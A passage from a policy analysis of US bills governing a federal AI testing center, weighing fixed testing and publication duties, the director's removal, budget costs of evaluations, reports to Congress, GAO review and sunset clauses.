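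Fixed duties also make neglect harder to hide, though people can't always sue to enforce them. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take an action only if it is discrete and the law requires it. H.R. 9363's duty to publish a definition within 180 days looks discrete. Its duty to "conduct evaluations and assessments" looks more like a general program, which courts usually leave to the agency. A duty to test a named category of model before a set date would be easier to enforce, if someone with a legal stake sued.

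The law can ensure that testing happens more easily than it can ensure that testing is done well. Even under an enforceable duty, a hostile director could meet the deadline by running a ten-minute benchmark on every model. Congress can require a test of hacking ability, but it can't easily require evaluators to spend a month fixing the model's tools and reading transcripts, which is what made the o1 test useful.

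### Collin Burns and the budget

The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became head of the Center in April 2026, which is good evidence against giving one person unlimited discretion. If Congress had passed a vague law because it trusted Burns, someone else would have held those powers within a week. Burns had also just come from Anthropic, and a competitor might worry about such an official deciding which companies' models to test. A fixed rule about which models the Center tests would protect Anthropic from its enemies in the White House, and would protect its competitors from a director friendly to Anthropic.

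None of the four bills would have kept Burns in his job. H.R. 9363 requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but gives the director no fixed term and no protection from removal. H.R. 8516 puts the Director of NIST in charge of the Center and lets him choose someone else to run it. The Energy Secretary, who would run the program under S. 2938, serves at the president's pleasure.

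Congress could require the White House to give notice and reasons before removing the Center's head, as it already does for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. A notice rule would probably do little beyond making a removal more embarrassing.

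The Center's evaluations also continued after the removal, but officials outside the Center ordered it to stop publishing results on American models. H.R. 9363 would not have prevented those orders, because a director who "may" publish is also free to obey an order not to. A duty to publish an unclassified summary within 90 days would have made the orders unlawful. Publication is probably the best use of a fixed duty, since the Center has shown that it will run the tests without one.

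The Center's budget of about $15 million is a better argument for discretion, because a duty to test everything could use up all of it. Suppose a careful evaluation takes six people a month, at $25,000 per person including overhead, for a total of $150,000. Computing may add little, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network cost about $2,000 at the median price. If five companies each release four important models a year, the 20 evaluations cost $3 million, a fifth of the budget. A loose definition that covers 200 models would raise the cost to $30 million, twice the budget. A law that requires testing therefore needs either a narrow definition of the models it covers or much more money.

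The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a proposed rule that would hold back models until the Center had assessed them. The rule would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity." A developer could face a long wait, or the Center could approve models after a superficial look. Both seem likely if Congress adds duties without adding staff.

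Transformer reports that members of the House Science Committee tried to raise the funding in H.R. 9363 toward the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft, but a procedural rule held them to the $20 million ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee had set. The bill only authorizes the $20 million, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

H.R. 9363 would help the Center recruit by letting the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. That is still far below what AI companies pay, but a permanent office would be a more attractive employer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI rightly told Transformer that the bill would let the Center do roughly what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

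### Rules that leave room for judgment

Congress could require a minimum schedule, which would be stricter than "may" but looser than a detailed test plan. For example, the law could require the Center to run seven evaluations a year for hacking and biological risks, covering the strongest model from each of the five American companies with agreements and the two strongest Chinese open-weight models. The director would choose the methods and could test anything else. At $150,000 each, the seven evaluations would cost about $1 million, or 7% of the 2026 budget. The Center has averaged about two evaluations a month since its first agreements, so it could clearly manage seven a year.

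A yearly schedule has a gap, because a developer could release its strongest model the week after the test. It would be better to require a test each time one of these companies releases a new top model. The director might also do only the minimum of seven evaluations, but that would still be an improvement on H.R. 8516, which requires none.

The schedule can't force a developer to share an unreleased model while access is voluntary. Congress could deal with that by requiring the director to publish an explanation within 30 days whenever a covered model launches untested. The director would choose from a few standard explanations: the developer declined, the Center lacked staff, or an earlier test of a nearly identical model was enough.

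Suppose that in one year the Center tested 12 of 20 covered models, developers refused to share five, and the Center lacked staff for three. Congress would know that more money could get the last three tested, but that only compulsory access could get the other five tested. Nobody outside the government and the companies can work this out now. The rule would make cooperation a little less voluntary by putting pressure on companies that refused, but that seems acceptable because they could still refuse and explain why. The list would have to use the Center's public definition of a covered system, since the NSA's threshold is classified.

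Reports to Congress are an even lighter requirement, but the bills differ widely in what the reports must cover. S. 3952 would require a report on the consortium, which could be excellent even in a year when the Center tested nothing. H.R. 8516 would require the Center's measures of success but not its results against them. H.R. 9363 would require more useful material, including emerging dangerous capabilities and staff shortages, but the report would come from the Commerce Secretary, who could soften the director's blunt findings. S. 2938 would require the most relevant information, a yearly summary of the test findings.

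A good report would list each covered model, the tests, the results and any unexplained gaps, with the details in a classified part. The director should send it directly to the committees. Members would still have to read it, but even a busy committee could easily notice a missing or empty report.

Outside review can mean checking the developers or the Center. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers to check developers, and the government is already moving toward outside audits without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a new industry of assessors is needed for only about five frontier developers, and argues that the government might do the work faster and more independently.

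That is probably right about independence from the developers, since an auditor that a company hires wants to be hired again. It's less convincing about independence from politics, given what the White House did to the Center in 2026.

Congress could use an existing agency, GAO, to check the Center. Every two years, GAO could read a random sample of the Center's evaluations, including unpublished ones, and report on whether the tests were careful and whether officials had interfered. GAO answers to Congress, so the White House couldn't order it to stop. It would need staff with clearances and technical skill, but its chatbot investigation suggests it can find suitable experts. A review every two years would come too late to correct a particular release decision, but officials might be less likely to interfere if they knew a review was coming.

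The last way to combine fixed rules with a fast-changing subject is to give the law an expiry date, which is meant to make Congress reconsider rules that may no longer fit. H.R. 9363 would lapse after five years, H.R. 8516 after six and S. 2938 after seven. But Congress often fails to act. It has had versions of S. 3952 before it since April 2024 without passing one, so a useful law with an expiry date is as likely to lapse by accident as to be improved.

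The House bills' sunset provisions also have problems. H.R. 9363 authorizes money through the end of fiscal year 2032, in September. If it became law in March 2027, the section would expire in March 2032, six months before the authorization ends. The same section contains the rule that keeps companies' information confidential, and the bill does not specify whether files from earlier years would still be protected after it expires. Developers might become less open as that date approached, when Congress would need good evidence to decide whether to renew the program.

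It would make more sense to put the expiry date on the parts that go out of date, such as the definition of a covered system and any required list of tests. The director could be required to review and republish these every two years. The Center, its duty to report and the protection of company files could be permanent. If a director missed the deadline, the old definition should stay in force until a new one replaced it, with a notice to Congress that the review was late. Otherwise a hostile director could end all the required testing by doing nothing.
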